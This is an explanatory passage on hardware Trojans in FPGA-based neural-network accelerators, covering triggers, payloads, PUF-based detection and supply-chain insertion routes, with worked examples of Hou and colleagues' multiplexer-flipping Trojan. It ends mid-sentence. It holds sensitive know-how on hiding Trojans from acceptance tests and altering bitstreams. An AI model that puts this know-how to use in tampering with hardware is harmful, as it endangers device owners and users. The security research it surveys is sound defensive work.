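# Hardware Trojans in FPGA-based neural-network accelerators: how interconnect tampering can be detected

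## What are an FPGA accelerator, a hardware Trojan and a physically unclonable function?

A hardware Trojan is malicious circuitry hidden in a chip or in a design loaded onto one. It usually stays inactive until a rare condition occurs, then leaks data, stops the device or makes it compute wrong answers. One possible target is the neural-network accelerator, a circuit that does the arithmetic of a trained network faster or with less power than a general-purpose processor. Some accelerators run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that take their logic and wiring from a file loaded after manufacture.

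Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, built a Trojan for an FPGA-based neural-network accelerator. It changes which arithmetic unit feeds which, without altering the multipliers or the memory. They also proposed detecting it with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so that two chips with the same design produce different outputs. How well this detection can work depends on how the accelerator, the Trojan and the PUF are built.

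### The FPGA and its bitstream

An FPGA is a large grid of small logic blocks, with wires running between them and switches where the wires meet. The basic logic cell is the look-up table (LUT), a small memory in which the input signals form an address and the output is the bit stored at that address. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer, 2018) starts with a two-input LUT, which has four addresses and therefore four configuration bits. The LUT behaves as an AND gate if those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, and as an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ, if they are 0, 1, 1, 0. A LUT with n inputs needs 2ⁿ bits, so a six-input LUT holds 64.

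Flip-flops sit next to the LUTs. They are one-bit memories that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. Vendors group LUTs and flip-flops in slightly different ways. AMD's logic block, for example, has two slices, each with four six-input LUTs and eight flip-flops, according to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026). The blocks connect to channels of parallel wires, and switchboxes where the channels cross carry signals from one channel into another. Each of these connections has its own switch, which a configuration bit turns on or off.

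The bitstream is the file that holds all of these bits: the contents of the LUTs, the state of the routing switches and the settings of the on-chip memories. Kastner and colleagues count more than a billion bits for a large chip. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020) explains how software produces the bitstream. A designer describes the circuit in a hardware description language, and a synthesis tool translates the description into a netlist, which is a list of components and the connections between them. The tool then assigns each component to a place on the chip, routes the wires and writes out the bitstream. Changing one connection in the finished design can require changing only a few bits.

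FPGAs also contain fixed-function blocks for common jobs that would otherwise be built out of LUTs. Digital signal processing (DSP) blocks multiply and add, and block RAMs store data. Taka (2026), in *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, describes newer chips with more specialised hardware. AMD's Versal devices place an array of small vector processors beside the programmable logic, and Intel's Stratix 10 NX replaces the DSP blocks with units specialised for the dot products of neural networks. Hou and colleagues worked on an older kind of chip, a Xilinx Zynq, where the designer builds the accelerator from ordinary programmable logic and DSP blocks.

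### Convolution on an array of processing elements

A convolutional neural network, the type most often used on images, spends most of its effort on one operation. A kernel, which is a small grid of trained weights, slides across the input. At each position the hardware multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. In the notation of Mousouliotis and Keramidas (2026), in *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications*, slightly simplified, the output at row y and column x of channel c is

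$$O(y,x,c)=B(c)+\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{d} I(yS+i,\;xS+j,\;d)\cdot W(c,i,j,d)$$

Here I is the input, W the weights and B a constant called the bias. The indices i and j run over the rows and columns of the kernel, and d runs over the input channels (red, green and blue for a colour photograph). S is the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step.

Take one channel, a stride of 1, no bias, and these two grids:

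$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\3&1&2\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the kernel over the top left corner, the sum is 1×1 + 2×0 + 3×2 + 1×(−1) = 6. One step to the right, the sum is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 2. The two lower positions give 2 and −1, so the output is a two-by-two grid.

Real networks repeat this on a much larger scale. According to Mousouliotis and Keramidas, processing one image takes about 352 million multiply-and-add steps in SqueezeNet v1.1, a network designed to be small, and about 15.5 billion in VGG-16, an older and much larger one. Software and hardware often rearrange the sums into one large matrix multiplication. According to Taka, matrix multiplication accounts for up to 90% of the running time of deep-learning workloads.

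An accelerator uses many processing elements (PEs), units that multiply and add, working in parallel. In the toy example, four PEs could each hold one weight. For the first position they produce 1, 0, 6 and −1, and a chain of adders sums these to 6, while a second group of four PEs computes the neighbouring output, 2. Actual designs vary in how much each PE does. In Mousouliotis and Keramidas's accelerator, each PE performs several multiplications in parallel and sums the results in its own tree of adders. In a systolic array, a common alternative, the PEs form a grid and pass data to their neighbours every clock cycle. Forcha and colleagues note that Google's Tensor Processing Unit used a 256 by 256 grid, with the weights held in place while the data moved through it.

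Groups of four PEs suit a two-by-two kernel, but a three-by-three kernel needs nine products in every sum. To use the same PEs for both, designers regroup them with multiplexers (MUXs), switches that pass on one of several input signals according to control bits. A MUX at the edge of a group can either start a new sum or continue from the neighbouring group's result. If it selected the wrong input in the toy example, the second group could output 8, the sum of both results, instead of 2, even though every multiplication was correct.

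### One engine for every layer, or hardware for each layer

Mousouliotis and Keramidas divide FPGA designs for convolutional networks into two groups. A single computation engine has one array and runs the network's layers through it one after another, loading new weights and inputs each time. It can serve many networks without a new bitstream, provided they stay within the sizes it was built for. A streaming, or dataflow, design gives each layer its own hardware block and passes the data from one block to the next. *Toolflows for Mapping Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs* (2018) notes that this lets the designer optimise each block for its layer.

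The gain can be large. In figures collected by Forcha and colleagues, FINN, a 2017 streaming design with single-bit weights and activations, classified 12.3 million images of handwritten digits per second at 21 watts. The drawback is that the hardware is built for one network, so changing the network means loading a new bitstream, and a big network may not fit on the chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a compromise called "folded" pipelines, in which a smaller compute engine processes several channels or layers in turn.

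A reusable engine that handles several kernel sizes needs MUXs whose control bits change while it runs, and an attacker who wants to tamper with the interconnect can target those bits. A pure streaming design can wire most of its connections once, so it has fewer of these bits to attack, though its connections are still in the bitstream. Hou and colleagues' accelerator, RNA, is reusable and switches between three kernel sizes.

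### Four things called "interconnect"

The literature uses one word for four sorts of wiring, and a result about one of them often does not carry over to another.

| Wiring | What it joins | What determines the connections |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA routing | LUTs, flip-flops, DSP blocks and memories | The bitstream, when it loads |
| Multiplexer network | The accelerator's PEs | Control bits, which can change from layer to layer |
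| On-chip bus | The accelerator, the processor and memory | Requests and addresses sent during operation |
| Die-to-die wiring | Separate pieces of silicon in one package | The package's design, sometimes with programmable routers |

From here on, "the interconnect" with no further label means the multiplexer network, whose full name is the reconfigurable interconnection network. In the simplest layout, each PE connects to its immediate neighbours in a mesh, and richer layouts add longer links. Hou and colleagues point out that all these layouts rely on MUXs, and that well-known accelerators such as Eyeriss and Thinker use MUXs for the same purpose. A MUX with two inputs needs one control bit, and one with four inputs needs two. The full set of control bits for one kernel size is called a configuration word.

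On an FPGA, the multiplexer network is made of LUTs and FPGA routing, so the first two rows of the table describe hardware that physically overlaps. An attacker who wants PE 3 to receive the wrong signal could alter the routing in the bitstream, which makes the fault permanent, or add a circuit that flips a control bit at a chosen moment. A check that reads the control bits might detect the flipped bit, but it could not directly detect rerouted wires.

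The bus, which usually follows a standard protocol such as AXI, carries weights and images into the accelerator and results out. Die-to-die wiring connects dies that sit side by side in one package on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wires between them. *InterPUF* (2026) uses similar vocabulary, but it concerns die-to-die wiring and proposes PUF-based authentication for reconfigurable interposers.

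### Trigger and payload

A Trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a chosen condition, and the payload does the harm once that condition holds. Until then the Trojan is dormant. Either part can be as small as a single logic gate (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*).

Triggers fall broadly into two types. A combinational trigger depends only on signals present at the same instant. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a Trojan that inverts a target signal, P, when two internal signals, T1 and T2, both equal 1. It needs only two gates, an AND gate that combines T1 and T2 and an XOR gate that combines the result with P. The XOR gate inverts P when the AND gate outputs 1 and otherwise passes it through unchanged.

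A trigger that watches only two signals would fire too often to stay secret, going off a quarter of the time if both were random. An attacker therefore picks signals that are rarely active, or watches more of them. A trigger that needs 24 random bits to match a pattern fires about once in 16.8 million tries, so a test with 100,000 random inputs would have roughly a 0.6% chance of setting it off. Real signals are seldom random, so the true rate depends on the data.

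A sequential trigger has memory, and the simplest example is a counter. *TroPUF* (Marcarelli and Rezaei, 2026) uses one that adds 1 at every start pulse and activates the payload when the total reaches a threshold. In neural-network hardware, the counter can count inferences (completed runs of the network), as *HAMLOCK* (2025) proposes. A 20-bit counter takes about a million inferences to fill, which is nearly ten hours for a camera system handling 30 images a second. The trigger doesn't depend on any special image, so a short acceptance test would miss the Trojan whatever inputs the tester chose.

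### PUFs and how to judge them

Wires and transistors of the same design differ slightly in speed from chip to chip, and a PUF turns such differences into bits. Its input is called a challenge and its output a response, and together they form a challenge-response pair (CRP). An arbiter PUF, for example, sends a signal along two nearly identical paths, which the challenge selects, and outputs which path was faster. Other PUFs read the values that memory cells happen to take at power-on. Arbiter PUFs accept a huge number of challenges, which suits them to repeated checks. Memory-based PUFs accept far fewer and are more often used to generate secret keys, as Imam, Javaid and Munir (2026) explain in *A Novel FPGA Delay Structure to Improve Ease of Implementation*.

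Using a PUF takes two steps, which *DUFT* (2026) describes for ordinary authentication. The first is enrolment, in which the device's owner applies a set of challenges in a secure environment and stores the responses. Later, anyone holding the record sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the stored one. Noise can change the responses, so enrolment often includes filtering. In its simulations, *InterPUF* applies each challenge several times, takes the majority response and keeps only the challenges with the most stable responses.

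A match shows that the chip is the same one, but not that the rest of the circuit is unchanged. A PUF in its own area of an FPGA could keep giving correct responses while a Trojan altered the accelerator next to it. A PUF can therefore detect tampering only if its responses depend in some way on the circuit it protects.

Three measures describe how good a PUF is. All of them count bits, and two use the Hamming distance (HD), the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. Imam and colleagues define uniqueness as the average distance between chips given the same challenges. Let h(a,b) be the share of response bits in which chips a and b differ, that is, their Hamming distance divided by the length of the response. With k chips there are k(k−1)/2 pairs to average over:

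$$\text{Uniqueness}=\frac{\sum_{a<b}h(a,b)}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Reliability compares a chip with itself. If h₁ to hₘ are the shares of bits in which m later measurements differ from the enrolled response, then

$$\text{Reliability}=1-\frac{h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_m}{m}$$

Both results are usually written as percentages.

Uniformity is simply the percentage of 1s in a response.

Suppose chip A returns 10110010 and chip B returns 11100001. The responses differ in four of eight bits, so uniqueness is 50%, the ideal. At 0% the chips would be indistinguishable, and at 100% each response would be the inverse of the other and just as easy to predict. Each response contains four 1s, so uniformity is also an ideal 50%. If a second measurement of chip A gives 10110011, one bit has flipped, so reliability for that measurement is 87.5%, against an ideal of 100%.

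Reliability matters most for detecting tampering, since the check is for responses that have changed since enrolment. The mismatch rate is the share of responses that differ from the enrolled ones. A PUF with 97% reliability has a mismatch rate of about 3% even without tampering.

Good values are hard to get on an FPGA. The designer of a custom chip can lay out the two racing paths as mirror images, but on an FPGA the paths have to use the wires already there. If one route is longer by design, the same side tends to win on every chip, whatever the manufacturing differences. Lombardi, Barbareschi and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation of FPGA-based Physical Unclonable Functions*, list 13 arbiter PUFs on FPGAs with uniqueness from about 15% to 51%. Even the good scores deserve some caution because the samples are small. No design with a known number of chips was tested on more than 21, and three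 were tested on only one. Some researchers make up for a shortage of chips by placing copies of the PUF at different spots on one FPGA and treating each copy as a separate device. Lombardi and colleagues warn that this can mislead, since different regions of the same FPGA do not behave alike.

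## Where can malicious circuitry enter an FPGA design?

An attacker could add a Trojan at any of the stages an FPGA design passes through. In *FPGA Bitstream Security*, Duncan, Rahman and colleagues trace a design from the companies that sell ready-made circuit blocks to the system integrator, who combines the blocks and generates the bitstream, then to the programmer who loads it and the device in the field. Hou and colleagues group Trojans by what the attacker alters: the chip's fabric (the silicon itself), the design tools or the bitstream. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026), which concerns cryptographic circuits on FPGAs, groups them in much the same way.

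Some of these attacks need little access. In *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), its guidance for military buyers, the US National Security Agency starts with the attacks it considers to need the fewest resources and bring the attacker the most benefit. They require one point of access, public technology and less than six person-years of expert effort. An employee without a security clearance or a network connected to the internet counts as a point of access.

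The stage at which a Trojan is inserted also matters for a PUF check, which compares a device's responses with those recorded at enrolment. A Trojan inserted later may change the responses, but the recorded responses already include any effect of a Trojan that was in the design at enrolment.

### Bought-in blocks and the design team

Few teams write a whole design themselves. Duncan and colleagues cite a 2019 Xilinx chip with over nine million logic cells. Using much of its capacity often takes a large team, older in-house designs and blocks from other companies, called intellectual property (IP) cores.

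According to the NSA, someone can insert a Trojan into a purchased block while the seller develops it, during delivery, or while the files are stored at the buyer's design centre. An employee of the seller can do this during development with only their normal work access. The buyer can detect changes made after the seller signed the file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the seller signed. However, this check misses a Trojan that the seller's staff inserted before signing. Functional tests are also a weak check for such a Trojan, since they mostly confirm that the block does what the buyer ordered, which a dormant Trojan doesn't affect.

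The buyer could read the code instead, unless the seller has encrypted it. Duncan and colleagues note that FPGA vendors' software supports encrypted blocks, which protect the seller against copying. The NSA tells buyers to accept only readable source code, which rules out these blocks.

An insider on the buyer's own staff with access to the project could also alter the source code or configuration settings, or replace the finished bitstream with one built using the same tools and keys. An intruder on the company's network might be able to do the same. The NSA also warns about changes to the test bench, the code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks the outputs. If an insider removes the tests that exercise the altered part of the design, the design passes the remaining tests.

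### Compilers and synthesis tools

Accelerator designers often work in C++ or start from a trained network. A high-level synthesis (HLS) tool translates the C++ into a hardware description, which synthesis and routing tools then map onto the FPGA. An attacker who controls one of these tools doesn't need access to the design team and can add a Trojan after the last version of the design that anyone reads.

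Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, examined how attackers could compromise chip-design software through the libraries and other components it depends on. They list 717 possible attacks and rate 60 as highly feasible, based on evidence from the software they analysed. The 717 are conceivable combinations of entry points, methods and design stages, not flaws they found. They carried out three of the attacks on a set of open-source tools for designing custom chips. FPGA designs go through comparable synthesis and verification steps.

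Malicious circuitry can also enter between steps. FPGA software often saves checkpoints during synthesis and routing, and Duncan and colleagues point out that an insider could edit these files. A source-code review would miss the change because it isn't in the source. Equivalence checking, which compares the logic of the finished netlist with the source, is meant to find such differences, but Hashmat and colleagues note that an attacker could compromise the checking step too.

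A separate team can also repeat the build with an independently obtained copy of the tools and compare the bitstreams, as the NSA recommends. This detects a copy that someone altered on the way to the customer, but not malicious code in the vendor's official release, because both builds will then contain the same Trojan.

### FINN-Tro: a Trojan from the compiler

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) demonstrated a toolchain attack on FINN, an open-source framework that turns a trained neural network into a streaming accelerator. They believe theirs is the first Trojan to target FINN's compilation process, although an earlier one attacked Vitis AI, AMD's reusable engine.

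The attacker in this threat model can modify FINN's software but has no access to the training data or the trained model. The attacker could be a rogue developer or an outsider who controls part of the build environment. The malicious change enters when FINN generates the C++ code for the hardware. The network and its weights are unchanged, so inspecting the model file would not reveal the Trojan. The Trojan sits in the last layer of the generated hardware, which computes a score for each class. The next block picks the class with the highest score.

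FINN checks the design by simulating it at selected build steps and comparing the output with a golden reference, here the known correct output. Each check resets the design and then runs a single input, so the Trojan's trigger, which counts inferences, never counts past one. Repeating the check with different images would make no difference, because each run resets the count.

Ahmed and colleagues tested two networks on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board with a Xilinx Zynq chip. One was a four-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits), and the other was a 12-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each network, they built a clean accelerator and six with Trojans, one for each combination of two triggers and three payloads. The periodic trigger fired at every fifth inference, while the persistent one fired at the fifth and stayed on. The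 payloads raised the score of class 3, lowered it, or swapped the scores of two classes.

| Payload | Trigger | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one score | Periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one score | Persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | Persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
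| Lower one score | Periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower one score | Persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Most of these numbers are easy to predict. When the first payload is active, the accelerator assigns every image to class 3, which is right about one time in ten. If the payload is active for every fifth inference, the expected accuracy on MNIST is 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12%, or about 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%. Swapping two of the ten scores makes most answers for those two classes wrong, so accuracy falls by roughly a fifth. The mildest version lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.90 percentage points, which a user could easily attribute to another cause.

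The Trojans were small, increasing the number of LUTs by at most 6.71% for the MNIST design and 2.50% for the larger CIFAR-10 design. The slowest versions processed about 3.5% fewer images per second on MNIST and 1.5% fewer on CIFAR-10. Power stayed within 11 milliwatts of the clean designs, which drew 1.642 and 2.085 watts. (The article's text gives a limit of 9 milliwatts, but its figures include a difference of 11.) All six MNIST versions drew slightly less power than the clean one, so measuring total power would be unlikely to reveal the Trojan.

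The extra LUTs, up to 922 on MNIST, are a better clue, but only for someone who knows how many LUTs the clean design should use. For an automatically generated accelerator, that number would normally come from the same compiler.

Still, the experiment is stronger evidence about FINN's simulation than about testing in general. With a threshold of five, an ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would expose the worst versions almost at once. Ahmed and colleagues reply that an attacker could choose a higher threshold or a weaker payload. Longer testing helps only up to a point. At the MNIST accelerator's full speed, a 20-bit counter would fill in about 1.4 seconds, but a 40-bit counter would take about 17 days.

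FINN-Tro alters scores but does not change the connections between PEs. The access it assumes would probably also allow an interconnect Trojan, because a tool that generates a reusable engine also generates its MUXs and their control logic.

### The finished bitstream

Most FPGAs keep their configuration in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The board therefore stores the bitstream in a separate memory chip and loads it at every start. Someone who can write to that chip can change the hardware without opening the FPGA.

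According to Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) in *Patching FPGAs*, this attacker needs a copy of the bitstream, the ability to interpret and change it, and a way to get it back onto the victim's FPGA. The attacker could take the copy from an intercepted update, the memory chip or a neighbouring microcontroller, and doesn't need the original source code.

*Hardware Trojan Insertion by Direct Modification of FPGA Configuration Bitstream* (2013), which introduced this kind of attack, names the lack of public information about file formats as the main difficulty. By 2024, there was extensive public documentation for Xilinx's 7-Series chips. Puschner and colleagues used it to add circuits to finished bitstreams of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, without decoding the whole design. The added circuits recorded internal signals, exposed an encryption key and changed the instructions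 reaching a processor. The researchers could look up the signals they wanted in OpenTitan's source code, but an attacker with only the bitstream would have to find them by reverse engineering, for which tools exist.

The attack has also worked on a commercial product. In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2019) altered the bitstream stored in a Kingston USB drive certified under a US government standard for encryption products. The drive still appeared to encrypt its files, but the encryption was so weak that the attacker could recover them. In their scenario, someone intercepts the drive during delivery, changes it and sends it on. They estimate that the attack takes about a day after the preparatory work. It doesn't require access to the factory, as changing a custom chip would.

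Because the change comes after the design work, it bypasses simulation, code review and all other earlier validation. The last chance to stop it is when the FPGA loads the file. Many FPGAs can authenticate a bitstream, meaning they check cryptographically that it comes from an approved source and hasn't been altered. The NSA reports that all the major US vendors offer this on at least one chip family, but warns that techniques for subverting it are public. Puschner and colleagues cite many successful attacks on bitstream protection, some exploiting design flaws and others using physical measurements to extract the keys.

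Even sound authentication won't stop a Trojan that came in through a purchased block or a compiler, because the owner will sign it along with the rest of the design. A design can also change after loading, because many FPGAs let a running circuit rewrite parts of the configuration through an internal port. Puschner and colleagues describe earlier work in which an innocent-looking design used this port to assemble a Trojan later. According to the NSA, updates made during operation often get weaker authentication than the initial load.

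### Type I and Type II Trojans

Hou and colleagues divide bitstream Trojans into two types. Type I Trojans share no resources or area with the original circuit, while Type II Trojans connect to it and overlap with it.

A Type I Trojan can still do damage. The 2013 work added ring oscillators, loops of logic that switch continuously, to make the chip age faster. To add them, an attacker mainly needs to know which parts of the FPGA are free. But a circuit that is separate from the original design cannot change a particular calculation in it. Swierczynski and colleagues explain that this takes a Type II Trojan, and that the attacker has to understand the original design well enough to find the right logic. Their USB attack was Type II because it altered the encryption circuit itself.

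A Trojan that changes the connections between PEs must also be Type II, because it has to affect MUXs or wires that the accelerator already uses. Its added circuitry might still lie mostly in unused areas. Puschner and colleagues placed new logic in free cells, wired it using free routing, and connected it to selected signals of the original design. That connection makes the modification Type II under Hou and colleagues' definition, even though most of the added logic is separate.

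The difference affects what a PUF could detect. A Type II Trojan may alter the delay of a path that the PUF measures. A Type I Trojan leaves those paths unchanged and could influence them only indirectly, for example through heat or the supply voltage.

### The chip's fabric

Attackers can also alter the FPGA itself before anyone loads a design. Hou and colleagues mention that an untrusted foundry (the factory that makes the chip) or a rogue employee at the chip designer could add or remove gates or make the device less reliable. The NSA regards changes during manufacture as generally expensive, except for attackers who already produce counterfeit chips and so have done most of the work.

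An attacker at the foundry would have difficulty targeting an interconnect Trojan, because the foundry doesn't know which LUTs will become MUXs in a customer's accelerator, and the same LUT may do something different in another customer's design. The attacker would probably do better to target parts that every customer uses, such as the circuitry that loads and checks bitstreams.

If someone altered the fabric, inspection might not reveal it. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron-microscope images of custom chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. Such chips are built largely from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from a library. In every generation, they found cells that looked the same, or nearly so, but behaved differently, often producing opposite outputs. One person with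 access to the layout files could swap two such cells without the rest of the foundry knowing. Dorschel and colleagues used these swaps to design a backdoor in a small processor.

They did not examine FPGAs, and they accept that more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the cells. But this kind of inspection usually destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only samples.

An attacker could also replace the whole chip. The NSA suggests a physical unclonable function (PUF) as one of several checks for this. The owner loads a PUF into the FPGA, records its output and deletes the PUF, then repeats the measurement when the board comes back from assembly. This method doesn't test the accelerator, which isn't on the FPGA when the PUF runs.

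### Shared cloud FPGAs

Customers who rent FPGAs in a data centre face the same risks from bought-in blocks and tools, plus two more. The first is the cloud provider. Jin and colleagues explain that the provider compiles the customer's source code and combines it with its own control logic, so it can change almost anything.

The second is another customer on the same chip. Commercial services such as Amazon's did not let several customers share one FPGA when Jin and colleagues wrote in 2020, though researchers expected this to change. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on two AMD boards. They used FINN to build a neural network that behaves normally on random inputs, but certain inputs make so many of its signals switch at once that the supply voltage drops across the whole chip. Signals in a neighbouring circuit then arrive too late. In their experiments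 this caused errors in an encryption circuit, from which an attacker could work out the key.

The network passed the FPGA vendor's design-rule checks, which look for illegal or suspicious structures but cannot predict the effect of every input. The victim's own bitstream contained no Trojan, so comparing it with a clean copy would not have revealed the attack.

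## How does a Trojan in the interconnect corrupt a convolution?

The Trojan that Hou and colleagues built flips control bits in the multiplexers between processing elements (PEs). Every PE still multiplies correctly, but the accelerator adds up the wrong products. They tested it on the reconfigurable neural accelerator (RNA), which their group at Xi'an Jiaotong University designed.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2020) presented the attack in a conference paper, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections of Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, which reports the same hardware overhead and main accuracy figures as the 2024 article. The 2024 article adds the PUF-based detection.

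### How RNA adds up a convolution

RNA has 484 PEs in a 22-by-22 grid. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *An Energy-Efficient and Flexible Accelerator based on Reconfigurable Computing*. It broadcasts rows of the image to the PEs so that the chip moves less data. According to *RNA* (2022), a later version runs at 250 MHz on the Zynq XC7Z100, the chip that Hou and colleagues used for the Trojan.

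Each PE handles one row of the kernel, as the same group explains in *A Novel Two-Level Protection Scheme against Hardware Trojans* (2024). The next PE adds its own row's products to the result and passes the total on. A kernel with three rows therefore needs a chain of three PEs, and one with 11 rows needs 11.

RNA has two kinds of PE. A normal PE (NPE) multiplies and adds. A special PE (SPE) can also apply an activation function, in this case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU switched off, an SPE works like an NPE.

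Hou and colleagues explain the connections using a stretch of 12 PEs, NPE1 to NPE8 and SPE1 to SPE4. Seven MUXs, m1 to m7, control how the PEs form chains. Five of the MUXs take one bit each, while m4 and m7 take two, so a configuration word has nine bits.

| MUX | 3×3 kernel | 5×5 kernel | 11×11 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| m4 | 01 | 01 | 00 |
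| m5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| m7 | 00 | 10 | 01 |

In 3×3 mode, the 12 PEs form four groups of three. NPE1, NPE2 and SPE1 produce the sum S1, and NPE3, NPE4 and SPE2 produce S2. The other six PEs produce S3 and S4 in the same way. The MUX m1 sits between the first two groups. When its control bit is 0, the second group starts a new sum. When the bit is 1, SPE1's output goes into NPE3 and the sum continues, as the two larger kernels require. RNA can load a new configuration word in one to several clock cycles, so it can regroup its PEs between layers.

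### What one flipped bit does

The payload is an XOR gate that inverts a control bit whenever the trigger signal, t, is 1. In the case of m1, the MUX receives

$$m_1' = m_1 \oplus t$$

The effect is easiest to see with small numbers. Take this piece of an image and this kernel:

$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&1&1\\1&3&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first group of PEs applies the kernel to image rows 1 to 3, and the second group applies it to rows 2 to 4. NPE1 multiplies the top row of the kernel by the top row of the image and gets 1×1 + 0×2 + (−1)×0 = 1. NPE2 gets 1 and SPE1 gets 2, so S1 = 4. In the second group, NPE3 gets −3, NPE4 gets 5 and SPE2 gets 5, so S2 = 7.

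Now the Trojan flips m1 from 0 to 1. The first group's total enters NPE3, and the second group adds its own three rows on top:

$$S_2' = S_2 + S_1 = 7 + 4 = 11$$

The first group still outputs 4. The second output is wrong because it now mixes two patches of the image.

Flipping m3 instead cuts the second chain just before its last PE. In Hou and colleagues' notation, N3 and N4 are the contributions of NPE3 and NPE4:

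$$S_2' = S_2 - N_3 - N_4 = 7 - (-3) - 5 = 5$$

Only the bottom row of the kernel still contributes to the sum. If the Trojan flips m2, the sum loses only N3 and comes to 10. In this example the result goes up, because N3 was negative.

ReLU can hide some of these errors. If S1 and S2 were −4 and −7, both correct outputs would be 0 after ReLU, and the merged sum of −11 would also become 0. But if S1 were 9 and S2 were −7, the merged sum would be 2, where the correct output is 0. Each output of the next layer is computed from a patch of these values, so an error in one place can spread from layer to layer.

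The same flip has different effects in different modes. In 3×3 mode, flipping m1 joins two chains that should be separate. In the other two modes the chains should be joined there, so the flip cuts them. Hou and colleagues list the outcome for each of the one-bit MUXs:

| Kernel size | Flip m1 | Flip m2 | Flip m3 | Flip m5 | Flip m6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | S2 gains S1 | S2 loses 1 of 3 rows | S2 loses 2 of 3 rows | S4 gains S3 | S4 loses 1 of 3 rows |
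| 5×5 | S1 loses 3 of 5 rows | No change | S1 loses 4 of 5 rows | S2 loses 3 of 5 rows | No change |
| 11×11 | S1 loses 3 of 11 rows | S1 loses 4 of 11 rows | S1 loses 5 of 11 rows | S1 loses 9 of 11 rows | No change |

Three of the 15 flips change nothing. Hou and colleagues don't explain why, but these flips probably only change what an idle PE receives, since each mode has as many harmless flips as idle PEs. In 3×3 mode, four groups of three use all 12 PEs, and every flip does harm. Two groups of five leave two PEs idle, and two flips are harmless. A chain of 11 leaves one PE idle, and one flip is harmless. A Trojan on m2 or m6 would still damage a network with 3×3 kernels, so these MUXs are not safe in general.

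Hou and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent about m5. They give it the value 0 for both 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, so flipping it should connect two chains in both modes, but they list it as connecting them in 3×3 mode and cutting them in 5×5 mode. The 5×5 value is probably a misprint for 1, since a five-row chain in the second half of the stretch would need that connection. Their list of outcomes also leaves out m4 and m7. Each has two control bits, so a Trojan could switch it to more than one wrong setting.

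### Accuracy with the two triggers

Hou and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One monitors the configuration word and fires whenever RNA switches to a chosen kernel size. The other monitors the image data and fires when certain bits match the attacker's pattern. They ran LeNet on MNIST, and AlexNet and VGG on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes.

| Trigger | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
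| None (no Trojan active) | 98.21% | 86.82% | 90.26% |
| Configuration word | 8.93% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 20 bits of image data | 86.20% | 72.73% | 78.75% |

The abstract gives the Trojan's accuracy degradation as 8.93% to 86.20%, but those figures are the accuracies LeNet has left under the two triggers. The actual losses range from 11.5 percentage points (VGG with the image trigger) to 89.3 (LeNet with the configuration-word trigger). The abstract of the 2020 conference paper contains the same mistake, so quoting either abstract understates the loss at both ends of the range.

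With the configuration-word trigger, all three networks do about as well as random guessing, and two of them, AlexNet and VGG, score exactly 10.00%. RNA's wrong sums may have made each of these two networks give every image the same label. That would score exactly 10%, because CIFAR-10's test set has the same number of images in each class. Ahmed and colleagues also got 10.00% on CIFAR-10 with the FINN Trojan that assigns every image to class 3. Hou and colleagues do not report which classes AlexNet and VGG predicted.

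A trigger based on kernel size does the most damage, but it is also the easiest to notice. In their standard forms, VGG-16 uses only 3×3 kernels, LeNet uses 5×5, and AlexNet uses 3×3, 5×5 and 11×11. A Trojan that activates on 3×3 kernels would ruin VGG-16's results from the first image, and any accuracy test would reveal it. To keep the Trojan hidden, the attacker would have to pick a kernel size that the buyer uses in service but not during testing. For example, a Trojan that activates on 11×11 kernels would stay dormant through any number of tests with VGG-16.

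The results for the image trigger are harder to interpret, because Hou and colleagues do not say what share of the test images set it off. Suppose that share is p, and that accuracy on those images falls as far as it does with the configuration-word trigger. For LeNet,
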